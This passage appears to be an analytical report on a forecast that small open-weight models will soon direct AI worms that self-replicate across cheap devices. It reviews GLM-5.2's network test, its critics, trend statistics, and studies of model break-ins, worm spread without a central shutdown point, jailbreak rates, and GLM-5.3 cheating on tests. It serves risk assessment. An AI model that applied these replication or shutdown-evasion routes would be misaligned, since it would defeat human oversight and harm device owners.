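The test therefore identifies models that can complete the cycle well, but it is a poor measure of progress towards that point. A small model could improve for months while still scoring zero, then reach most of the machines once it got past its last obstacle, so anyone watching only this score would have little warning.

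### What five trials can establish

Four successes in five is 80%, but so few trials leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which contains every true success rate *p* that satisfies:

|0.8 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 5)

The left side is the distance between the observed rate and the true one. The right side is roughly how far chance could move the result of five trials. Solving for *p* gives a range from about 38% to 96%, so GLM-5.2 might reach the whole network nearly every time or less than half the time. Sixteen successes in twenty trials would have narrowed the range to between 58% and 92%.

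GLM-5.2 looks more reliable if each machine is counted separately. Each of the five trials had seven targets besides the start machine, or 35 in all. GLM-5.2 reached 34 of them, assuming the seven machines counted in its weakest trial include the start machine. The 35 results are not independent, because all the machines ran the same system. Still, a real worm that missed one device in 35 would be doing very well, so counting the weakest trial as a failure is strict.

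The gap between GLM-5.2 and the other models is unlikely to be luck. If Qwen3.5-9B also had five trials and was equally good at the task, the chance that all four full successes would come from GLM-5.2 is about 2%. If the other two models also had five trials each and all four models were equally good, the chance is about one in a thousand.

The small number of trials is a bigger problem when the result is used as a target for other models. A single set of five trials in December could easily give the wrong answer about whether a small model had caught up with GLM-5.2. A model that reached the whole network half the time would still score at least four out of five in about 19% of attempts at the test, and so would appear to have caught up. A model with a true success rate of 80% would score below four out of five about 26% of the time.

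### Which models are stronger than GLM-5.2?

Zhou and Freeman report that in their simplified tests, "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" replicated end to end. Reuters repeats the phrase and explains that the tests left out some security steps. But Nolan and The Dispute Index report that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested to finish.

Both statements are true if the stronger models are closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Claude models are the obvious candidates, since the researchers work at Anthropic. The word "only" also applies just to the models in the test, so an untested large open model might have passed too.

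"Replication" overstates what a closed model would do here. A Claude model directing this worm would install Llama on the eight machines rather than its own weights, and Anthropic could cut off the worm's access to Claude. GLM-5.2 is a more worrying reference level, even if stronger models exist, because nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy.

GLM-5.2's built-in restrictions wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the model's safeguards "allow assistance with agentic cyber exploit development", that is, helping an AI agent build tools that take advantage of security flaws. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its restrictions, than other Chinese open-weight models. But it adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

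The smaller models seem to have tried and failed to spread the worm in the eight-machine test, rather than refused. 量子位 describes them as completing individual steps but failing over the long sequence. A refusal would also have counted as a failure, so a capable model that declined to spread a worm could have scored zero too.

### Neither model copied itself

GLM-5.2 installed Llama, and Llama directed nothing once it was installed, so neither model replicated itself.

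Installing Llama instead of itself made the task far easier for GLM-5.2. To copy itself, it would have had to move a much larger file and find machines with enough memory to run it, and none of the emulated devices had enough. Using Llama would matter much less for a model as small as Qwen3.5-9B, which could probably learn to install itself if it could reliably install Llama. A model at the forecast's cutoff would need nearly four times as much memory as Llama.

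Even Llama would leave little or no memory free on the cheapest real devices. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill the 4 GB in one of the TV boxes, and Android needs memory too. The emulated devices probably had more memory than those boxes, unless the researchers compressed Llama further than usual.

The separate server is also a serious gap. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off", but the server in their test was such a point. Turning it off would have ended the spread and left some machines running an idle Llama model.

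The emulated devices also ran on cloud machines, which are in data centres. The researchers base their claim that a replicator could manage without a data centre on the TV-box experiment, in which they installed Gemma4-26B-A4B across fifteen boxes by hand. That model scored zero in the eight-machine test. Anthropic therefore had one model that could direct the copying and another that could run on cheap boxes, and its warning is about a future model that can do both.

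A small model that matched GLM-5.2's score would not necessarily be such a model. It could direct the worm from the same separate server, install Llama on all eight machines and reach the forecast's milestone without running on any device it had taken over. 量子位 overlooks this difference when it writes that models light enough for a TV box may be only months from replicating without help from a large cloud model.

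### Gregory Kurtzer's objections

Kurtzer, the Rocky Linux founder, made the most detailed criticism. According to The Dispute Index, he saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in the experiments, and thought the researchers had designed them to succeed.

He is right that Anthropic did not demonstrate a self-replicating model, since Zhou and Freeman themselves state that the directing model ran elsewhere. His objection is weaker against the claim that GLM-5.2 can carry out the steps that replication requires, because finding machines, moving files and repairing a broken installation are much the same work whichever model is in the files. The remaining doubt is about scale, because installing a very large model is harder than installing a small one.

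On hacking, Kurtzer complains that the researchers had "deliberately left unauthenticated" the access to the target machines. GLM-5.2 only had to find this open access. The researchers accept this and call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Saxton compares the open access to the missing check that let his own model try to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

How much that matters depends on the target. The analysis of the Kimwolf botnet found that some off-brand TV boxes shipped with a way in that needed no login, so the test was fairly realistic for those boxes. It gives almost no evidence about whether GLM-5.2 could get into a device with a password and current security updates.

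A login requirement would also lower the test score much more than it would hinder a worm. Suppose GLM-5.2 had an independent 50% chance of getting into each machine and then completed the remaining steps as reliably as before. Its chance of reaching all seven targets would fall below 1%, but it would still reach three or four of them on average, which is enough for a worm to keep spreading.

The result is an upper bound only on what GLM-5.2 could have done with this framework if the researchers had added a login and changed nothing else. A better framework might achieve more, and so might the same model with notes from earlier attempts, which helped Qwen3.5-9B considerably in the set-up task. For the same reason, the small models' scores of zero don't put an upper bound on their abilities.

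Kurtzer's objection about agency rests partly on the fact that GLM-5.2 was instructed to spread. This is a good objection to reading the post as a report of AI trying to escape, but the forecast is only about what models can do. Even with the instruction, GLM-5.2 had to work out what to do next and respond when something went wrong.

He also noted that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs. If that software started each new generation as well as the first, the model did not complete the last step of replication itself. This would be a real defect in a demonstration of self-replication but a minor one in practice, because starting a program on a machine that already has all the right files takes a few lines of ordinary code, which a worm's author could include in the payload.

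His broadest charge, that "the experiment was engineered to succeed", is the weakest. The researchers did remove obstacles, but three open models, including one with 80 billion parameters, made no progress on the same test with the same open access, so the design did not guarantee success.

### The other critics

The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv also objected, according to The Dispute Index, that the tests were simplified and did not show self-replication. The paper also describes them as "simplified", so the disagreement is over what conclusions simplified tests can support.

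The three zeros are stronger evidence about real devices in October 2026 than GLM-5.2's near-perfect result. GLM-5.2 succeeded on eight similar machines with no login, which doesn't show how it would do on a mixture of protected devices. But a model that can't install Llama even on a machine with no login is unlikely to do better on a protected one. The zeros are therefore mildly reassuring about small models, at least the ones in the test.

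Shwartz-Ziv's objection is therefore a good argument against extending the test's result to "commercial" devices, but a weaker one against the forecast's milestone, which is the score on the simplified test and not success in the wild.

Brandon Vigliarolo's article for The Register went further, accusing Anthropic of conjuring up a threat that doesn't exist yet to stoke fears of an AI apocalypse. The Dispute Index groups his objections with Kurtzer's. Zhou and Freeman agree that a full rogue replicator does not exist yet, so that part of the charge doesn't contradict their forecast, which is about the following months. The accusation of fearmongering is fairer as a criticism of the post's title, which combines separate experiments, than of its results, and Anthropic's motives don't change how many machines GLM-5.2 reached.

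Kurtzer's advice was to "stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities". By that standard, the test demonstrated that an open-weight model could direct a worm through a small, unprotected network and install a working language model on nearly every machine it reached. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick read the post in roughly this way, as a reminder to watch for when models become capable of something new.

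According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman end by comparing AI worms with the coding agents of 2024, which they say were also showing signs of life. Coding agents were unreliable in 2024, but they now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The comparison is reasonable for setting up inference, which mostly involves reading error messages and fixing software, so a model that gets better at programming should get better at that too. It is less helpful for the problems the eight-machine test left out, such as a TV box's limited memory, which better programming alone will not increase.

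## How was the end-of-2026 date worked out?

Zhou and Freeman got their date by extending a straight line through the scores of past small models until it reached GLM-5.2's level, according to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. They used open-weight models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of AI ability. The line rose by about 13.7 points a year, which would bring a small model level with GLM-5.2 around the end of 2026.

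The date therefore comes from a trend in general ability. The small models all scored zero in the eight-machine test, so there was no trend in those results to extend. Replication affects the calculation only through the choice of GLM-5.2 as the level of general ability that small models must reach.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A model from 2024 and one from 2026 have rarely taken the same tests, so the index estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

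expected score = σ(*k* × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and *k* describes how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150, so 13.7 points is about two-thirds of the gap between them.

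虎嗅网 does not name the models on the chart or give GLM-5.2's score, but the slope and the date are enough to estimate how far the small models were below it. The post was published 80 days before 31 December, and at 13.7 points a year, the line rises 3.0 points in that time. If the line reaches GLM-5.2's level on the last day of the year, it was about three points below that level in October.

### Catching up in six and a half months

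Z.ai first offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). It released the weights on 17 June, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported (2026, *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？*). Counting from the weights' release, a small model has 197 days, or about six and a half months, to catch up by 31 December.

That is fast given the difference in size. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives GLM-5.2's size as 744 billion parameters, about 25 times the forecast's cutoff. GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token, which is still more than a small model has in total.

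The table shows how the date changes if small models need longer. For each delay, the last two columns give the implied distance between the trend line and GLM-5.2, at a rate of 13.7 points a year.

| Delay after GLM-5.2's release | Small model catches up | Gap in mid-June | Gap on 12 October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5 months | 31 December 2026 | 7.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 9 months | 17 March 2027 | 10.3 points | 5.9 points |
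| 12 months | 17 June 2027 | 13.7 points | 9.3 points |

Each extra point in the gap makes the date 27 days later. If GLM-5.2's index score were one point too low and the small models' scores were one point too high, the crossing would move to late February 2027.

The rate of improvement matters less when the gap is only three points. At 10 points a year, the small models would close it by 30 January 2027, and at 20 points a year, by 6 December 2026. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how well the index measured GLM-5.2 and the small models in 2026, and much less on whether the small models keep improving at their historical rate for another eleven weeks.

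### How quickly small models have caught up before

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2025), Xiao and colleagues measured how much ability developers get out of each parameter. They worked out how many parameters a model from a standard reference family would need to match a given model's test results, then divided that by the number the model actually has. Among open models, the best value doubled about every three and a half months. If that continues, the time a small model needs to match a larger one is:

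delay in months = 3.5 × log₂(larger model's parameters ÷ smaller model's parameters)

For 744 billion and 30 billion parameters, this gives 16 months, or October 2027. That date is probably too late, because GLM-5.2 uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time and a dense model of the same size would be stronger. Counting only its 40 billion active parameters gives a delay of six weeks, which had already passed when the forecast came out. A common rule of thumb is to use the geometric mean of the total and active counts, √(744 × 40), or about 173 billion. This gives a delay of just under nine months, which puts the crossing in March 2027.

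This formula gives the forecast's six and a half months only if GLM-5.2 is equivalent to a dense model of about 109 billion parameters, which is at the generous end of the plausible range.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) offers a second comparison, between the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card and the best models of any kind. The smaller models trailed by 6 to 12 months. Epoch cautioned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to benchmarks.

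How well that range fits the forecast depends on how close GLM-5.2 was to the frontier. CAISI found it similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Adding 6 to 12 months to that date gives a range of August 2026 to February 2027, and the end of December is well within it. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in general ability. 财联社 describes its overall score on Artificial Analysis' index as comparable to that of the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Counting from GLM-5.2's own release gives a range of mid-December 2026 to mid-June 2027, so the forecast would be right only if the lag were close to 6 months.

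The second count is the better match because the ECI measures general ability. Both comparisons suggest that the end of 2026 was possible but early, and that spring 2027 was somewhat more likely. Both are imprecise because they rely mainly on models from 2025 or earlier, and small models may have improved faster since then.

There are also signs that size matters less than it used to. In a replication test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, while an older Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6% to 19%. The comparison slightly overstates the smaller model's advantage, since the larger one uses only 10 billion parameters for each token. But the newer generation's improvements evidently made up for much of the difference in size.

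Falling prices support the same conclusion, though less directly. In the October issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) writes that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Some of that drop presumably comes from smaller models doing the work of larger ones. But cheaper chips and sparser models also lower prices, and neither helps to fit a model into 15 GB.

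### How far open-weight hacking ability moved in 2026

Z.ai had replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 well before Anthropic used GLM-5.2 as a reference level. GLM-5.3 was already in use by 21 August, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Like GLM-5.2, it is not a small model, so it cannot fulfil the forecast, but it shows how much an open-weight developer could improve its models in about two months.

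Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. The company compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced about five months earlier as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. The security news site eSecurity Planet reported the result more cautiously, saying that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but did not equal it (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*).

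Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this comparison. But others reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. As quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI's 17 September assessment ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

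Epoch AI keeps a separate version of its index for cyber tasks, the Cyber ECI. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 has the highest score of the open models on this index, and that the best closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at a cost of about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

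The best open-weight model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 in June and close to Mythos Preview by September. The gap with closed models did not obviously shrink, because those models also improved. CAISI's comparison put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in June, and Epoch's put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but the two used different tests, so the larger figure doesn't show that the gap grew.

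This progress has limited relevance to the forecast's date. The eight-machine test required no exploit, so a small model could reach the milestone without any of GLM-5.3's new skills. Those skills would matter later, on real devices with some protection. The progress affects the date more directly through training, because developers commonly train small models on the output of large ones. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so anyone making a small model can train it on better output than GLM-5.2 produced.

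### What a good fit can hide

虎嗅网 reports that the line had an R² of 0.95. R² measures how closely a set of points follows a line, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The points therefore follow the line closely, but the month when it will cross a threshold is less certain than an R² of 0.95 might imply.

Suppose the models on the chart came out at an even pace over two years. The typical distance between a model's score and the line would then be:

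(13.7 × 2 ÷ √12) × √(0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 1.8 points

At 13.7 points a year, that is about seven weeks of progress. Over three years, it would be ten weeks. The forecast covered less than twelve weeks, so ordinary scatter around the line could move the crossing up to November or well into 2027.

R² can also be high even if the pace of improvement has changed. If small models had improved steadily for one year and then at twice or half that pace for the next, with no scatter, a straight line fitted to both years would still have an R² of 0.97. The table shows what each case would mean if the fitted line rose by 13.7 points a year and reached GLM-5.2's level on 31 December.

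| Pace over the past two years | R² of a straight line | Small models reach GLM-5.2's level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13.7 points a year throughout | 1.00 | 31 December 2026 |
| 9.1 points, then 18.3 | 0.97 | Late October 2026 |
| 18.3 points, then 9.1 | 0.97 | May 2027 |

The choice of models could also make the fit look better than it is. 虎嗅网 refers to a series that the researchers selected. If they kept only models that set a new record for their size, every point would be higher than the one before, and almost any such series looks fairly straight. Selecting record-holders is reasonable, because the forecast comes true if even one small model succeeds, but it makes the fit of 0.95 less impressive.

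Models from different years are also hard to compare. Cloutier and colleagues argue against measuring every model on one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is "a product of a particular era". A benchmark is too hard for older models and becomes too easy to separate newer ones. The ECI partly avoids this problem by using models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks to link the two. That link is weak where few small models have been tested on the newer benchmarks, and a score can then depend heavily on which benchmarks people happened to run.

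### Why the date could be too early

A small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still fail the replication test, because the index averages many skills that improve at different rates. Between Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, the score on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose by 16 points to 78%, according to Artificial Analysis. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by only 3 points to 89%. Setting up inference on an unfamiliar device is much more like command-line work than like answering science questions. If a small model gained most of its points on science questions, its index score would overstate how close it was to GLM-5.2 on the skills that replication needs.

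Many benchmark questions also require only a single answer, so two models with nearly equal scores can perform very differently on a job that takes days, where errors build up.

Tuning to benchmarks has a similar effect. 财联社 reports that in June, during an online argument about when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Fable 5, Elon Musk thought catching up on benchmarks would be relatively easy but matching "true usefulness" would take longer. Sometimes a model inflates its score by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), published on the security site Help Net Security, covers tests by Irregular, which evaluates AI models for security risks. GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests, but in separate tests it broke its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. GLM-5.3 is a large model, but there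 is no obvious reason why a small one would cheat less.

A fixed size may also limit how much a model can improve, because thirty billion parameters can store only so many facts and replication requires a lot of obscure knowledge about drivers and library versions. Nobody has shown where that limit is. GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5.1 and scored 11 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index, so there was still plenty of room to improve at 744 billion parameters. But GLM-5.2 also wrote 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. Small models can make up for some missing knowledge by reasoning at length, but generating 43,000 tokens on the fifteen TV boxes would take almost 31 hours.

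The date also depends on when companies release new models. The trend line rises steadily, but only a handful of companies make good small models, and their releases come in batches. The forecast covers only models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, so a very good model with 35 billion would not count. If none of these companies released a strong model within that limit between October and December, the forecast would miss its date even if the trend was right.

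### Why it could be too late

GLM-5.2 may have more general ability than the test requires. The other open-weight models that Anthropic tested were much smaller, so the threshold could be anywhere between their level and GLM-5.2's. If a model three points weaker than GLM-5.2 could have completed the cycle, the trend line implies that small models had already reached the threshold when the post appeared.

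Progress may also have sped up. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this partly on the ECI, the index that Zhou and Freeman used.

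If small models had sped up by the same factor from October 2026, the remaining three points would have taken 40 days and the crossing would have come on 21 November. The ends of the range, 1.3 and 3 times, give 12 December and 8 November. But this is a weak reason to expect an early crossing. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research inside Anthropic, and the developers of small open models don't have Anthropic's unreleased systems. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

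A more practical reason is that a small model doesn't need to be good at everything to self-replicate. The trend describes general-purpose models that developers released for ordinary use. Someone who wanted a replicator could train a small model further on self-replication alone. The model would get worse at science and essay-writing, and its ECI score might even fall. Better software around the model would also help, as notes from earlier attempts helped Qwen3.5-9B. Neither improvement would show up on the researchers' chart.

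## Do other replication tests support the forecast?

In May 2026, five months before Anthropic published its forecast, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research) reported that a model within the forecast's size limit had copied itself from one server to another. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, broke into a target machine, installed its own weights there and got them running in 33% of its attempts. But the target had a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, twenty times as much as one of Anthropic's TV boxes had.

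That is the closest any outside group has come to what Anthropic describes. Other tests go back to 2023, and in most of them the researchers did a step that a real replicator would have to do itself.

### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

METR's 2023 paper on autonomous tasks, which introduced the term ARA, tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, two closed models of undisclosed size. The agents attempted a dozen separate tasks and completed only the easiest. One task was to set up GPT-J, an older open model, on a rented cloud server, so an agent that succeeded would still not have copied itself.

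In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the much bolder claim that Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. An online critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, answered "Yes and no" to whether the result was concerning. It noted gaps in the statistics and pointed out that the copies had only gone to "a separate filesystem".

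The Fudan group followed up with a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which gave 32 models ten trials each. A trial succeeded if both the model and its framework were running on the target and answered a greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B, which is just over the forecast's size cutoff, succeeded in 70% of trials. The results section gives Qwen2.5-14B a success rate of 30%, but the introduction gives 10% for a model of that size. Either way, a model half the size of the cutoff had copied itself at least once by March 2025.

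The researchers had made the job fairly easy, though. Their instructions included the passkey for a service that allocated the target, an isolated compartment on the same physical server with its own 80 GB processor. The folder the model had to copy already contained the scripts for starting the model and its framework. The researchers did leave some necessary software off the installation list, so the model had to notice what was missing. But the task was still to move and restart a working installation on familiar hardware, and it required no break-in.

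Anthropic's forecast takes its date from a trend in general ability. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between a model's general benchmark score and its success at replication, so general ability accounted for about half of the variation between models (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Coding scores alone did about as well, at 0.70. A general index is therefore a reasonable but loose guide to replication, and two models with the same score could easily differ by several successes in ten attempts.

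RepliBench, which UK AISI published in 2025, tested harder tasks, but each one separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test whether a model can obtain resources, exfiltrate its weights, install itself on new machines and stay there. UK AISI tested five frontier models and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many components of it and were improving quickly.

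The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as passed if any one of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about an even chance of passing. Air and colleagues cite a later UK AISI report in which success rates on replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

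*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, rates the larger Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. The two studies conflict less than those ratings imply, because Fudan tested an easy version of the whole task and UK AISI tested harder versions of the individual steps. The review bases its assessment of replication on these two studies from 2025, but the tests from 2026 are considerably stronger.

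### Palisade's break-in test, May 2026

Palisade's researchers required the models to break into the target machines by themselves. Each target ran a web application with a planted security flaw that exposed the machine's login details. A single prompt named the target and told the model to break in and install a copy. With the open-weight models, one agent broke in and then started a second agent to do the copying, so that neither reached its limit on text. The researchers counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests, even if it did nothing else.

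Qwen3.6-27B refused the task in 11 of 59 runs. The table follows the other 48.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
| --- | --- |
| Found the web application | 48 |
| Got the login details and full control of the machine | 28 |
| Copied its weights to the target | 27 |
| Got the copy running and answering | 16 |

Sixteen successes in 48 runs is a rate of 33%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 22% to 47%. Counting refusals as failures would lower the rate to 27%, but anyone running an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

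Zhou and Freeman wrote in October that small models "make mistakes" when they put the steps together. Palisade's result is consistent with that, since two-thirds of the runs failed. But a small model had completed the sequence 16 times with its own weights, which is much more impressive than the phrase suggests.

The study's highest figure was 81% (29 of 36 runs), for Claude Opus 4.6. This result is less relevant to the forecast because Opus could not copy its own private weights and installed the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

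The study claims that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both scored 33%, but that doesn't show they are equally good at replication. GPT-5.4 had to move and start a model more than four times as large, and it worked as a single agent with a different framework.

The Claude results are more useful as evidence of how quickly replication can improve. Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. Most of the last jump came from getting the installed model to answer once the inference software had started. Opus 4.5 started the software in 26 of 37 runs but got an answer in only 6 of them. Opus 4.6 started it in 34 of 36 runs and got an answer in 29.

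Open-weight models of a fixed size show signs of similar progress. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took full control of the target in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same number of parameters, took control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 4 of 31. The improvement in taking control is too large to be luck. The improvement in producing working copies might be luck, since if the two models were equally good, all four successes would come from the newer one about 9% of the time.

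Air and colleagues also let copies of Qwen3.6-27B go on to copy themselves. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the model on the first with one prompt. Each of the other three machines had a different flaw. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed the prompt on, and the new copy did the same to the third. The model on the third machine then copied itself to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help.

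This is full self-replication, except that the researchers had set up each machine so that it could reach the next target under a known name. It is also a single chain. At 33% per copy, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, so the chain proves that this can happen but not that it would happen often. In separate tests, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs from the original machine, 9% from a first-generation copy and 6% from a second-generation one. The decline may be due more to differences between the targets than to the copies.

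The study has two main weaknesses as evidence about real machines. The targets had no defences beyond the flawed application, and real applications rarely store a machine's login details where an intruder can read them, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in a comment to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly thought the research was valuable but expected a much less frightening outcome in a company with even moderate monitoring.

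Anthropic's forecast is about neglected household devices, so the test's hardware matters more than its lack of monitoring. All four machines in the chain had an Nvidia A100 or H100 with 80 GB of memory. Qwen3.6-27B's weights take up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 13.5 GB when compressed to 4 bits. Air and colleagues point out that the compressed weights would fit on a good gaming graphics card, though they did not run the test on one. The weights would not fit on a TV box. The machines were also ordinary Linux servers, not off-brand Android devices.

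### The AI worm of June 2026

Anthropic cites a second test, published a month after Palisade's, that used a much larger network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines made to look like a company's servers, workstations and IoT devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences. The researchers, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each.

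On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded, but other copies kept trying the machines that earlier ones had failed to enter. Some runs reached a seventh generation, meaning a copy seven steps removed from the original.

In these runs, the worm's software spread without the language model. The researchers had only 30 suitable processors for 15 simultaneous experiments, so they kept the model on a shared pool outside the network. Each copy sent its requests back through the copies that had created it to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. Turning off the pool would have left every copy without a model. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to have no single point of failure, but the spreading experiments did not test that part of the design.

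They tested installing the model separately, on the five machines meant to have their own processors, and gave the worm full access to each. The worm got the model running and launched a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. When the copy could rely on the shared pool, the success rate on the same machines was 94%. The difference comes from the extra work of setting up inference, which also caused trouble in Anthropic's and Palisade's tests.

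Zhou and Freeman summarise this earlier work as showing that agents can scan a network, exploit a weakness and copy model weights to a new machine. Guan and colleagues demonstrated each of those abilities but reported no run that combined breaking in with installing the model. Palisade's test combined them, so it would have been a better citation for that sentence.

The worm's model may also have been too large to count as small. The researchers describe it only as an open-weight model from 2025, compressed to fit on one processor with 80 GB of memory. A model with 30 billion parameters would have fitted without compression, since it takes up 60 GB at 16 bits, so theirs was probably larger. It was perhaps much larger, since 80 GB can hold well over 100 billion parameters at 4 bits.

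The most useful lesson for the forecast is that the software around the model helped it replicate. The model kept making errors when it set up software on new machines on its own, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged, installed and launched the worm, and left the model to fix whatever went wrong. With those tools, the model copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over.

Guan and colleagues argue that models of this size reason well enough to run a worm but lack the necessary knowledge, which a good framework can supply. To test this, they included three machines with security flaws that became public after the model's training. The framework looked up the published information, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A small model's limited capacity to store obscure facts may therefore matter less than it seems, because a text file can hold some of them.

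The experiment also suggests that household devices could help a worm spread without running its model. Machines without a suitable processor only gave the worm more places to attack from, while the model ran on other machines. An attacker could build that kind of worm without waiting for a small model that fits on TV boxes. It would need a few hijacked computers with good processors, whose owners might notice, but it would be much faster than a chain of fifteen boxes.

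### The combination nobody has tested

The table compares the tests in which a model had to produce a running copy. It leaves out METR's tasks and RepliBench, which scored the steps separately.

| Test | Model in charge | Who provided access? | Did it copy its own weights? | Target hardware | Did a copy make another? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues, smallest success they name | 14 billion parameters | Researchers | Yes | 80 GB data-centre processor | Not tested |
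| Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | The model broke in | Yes | 80 GB data-centre processor | Yes, in one chain |
| Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | The model broke in | No, it installed a Qwen model | Data-centre processors | Not tested |
| Guan and colleagues, spreading runs | Undisclosed, probably over 30 billion | The worm broke in | No, copies shared an outside model | Virtual machines, including simulated IoT devices | Yes, up to seven generations |
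| Guan and colleagues, installation test | The same model | Researchers | Yes | Data-centre or workstation processors | Not reported |

Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model did everything in the table except run on cheap hardware. Guan and colleagues' worm reached simulated IoT devices, but it relied on a model running elsewhere. So did Anthropic's own network test, in which GLM-5.2 spread an 8B model instead of itself.

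Nobody has reported a test in which a small model gets onto real household devices, installs its own weights across them, and then makes another copy using only the devices it has taken over. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) does not report such a test either. It is mostly about tiny models, with at most 1.2 million parameters, that are trained afresh in each generation.

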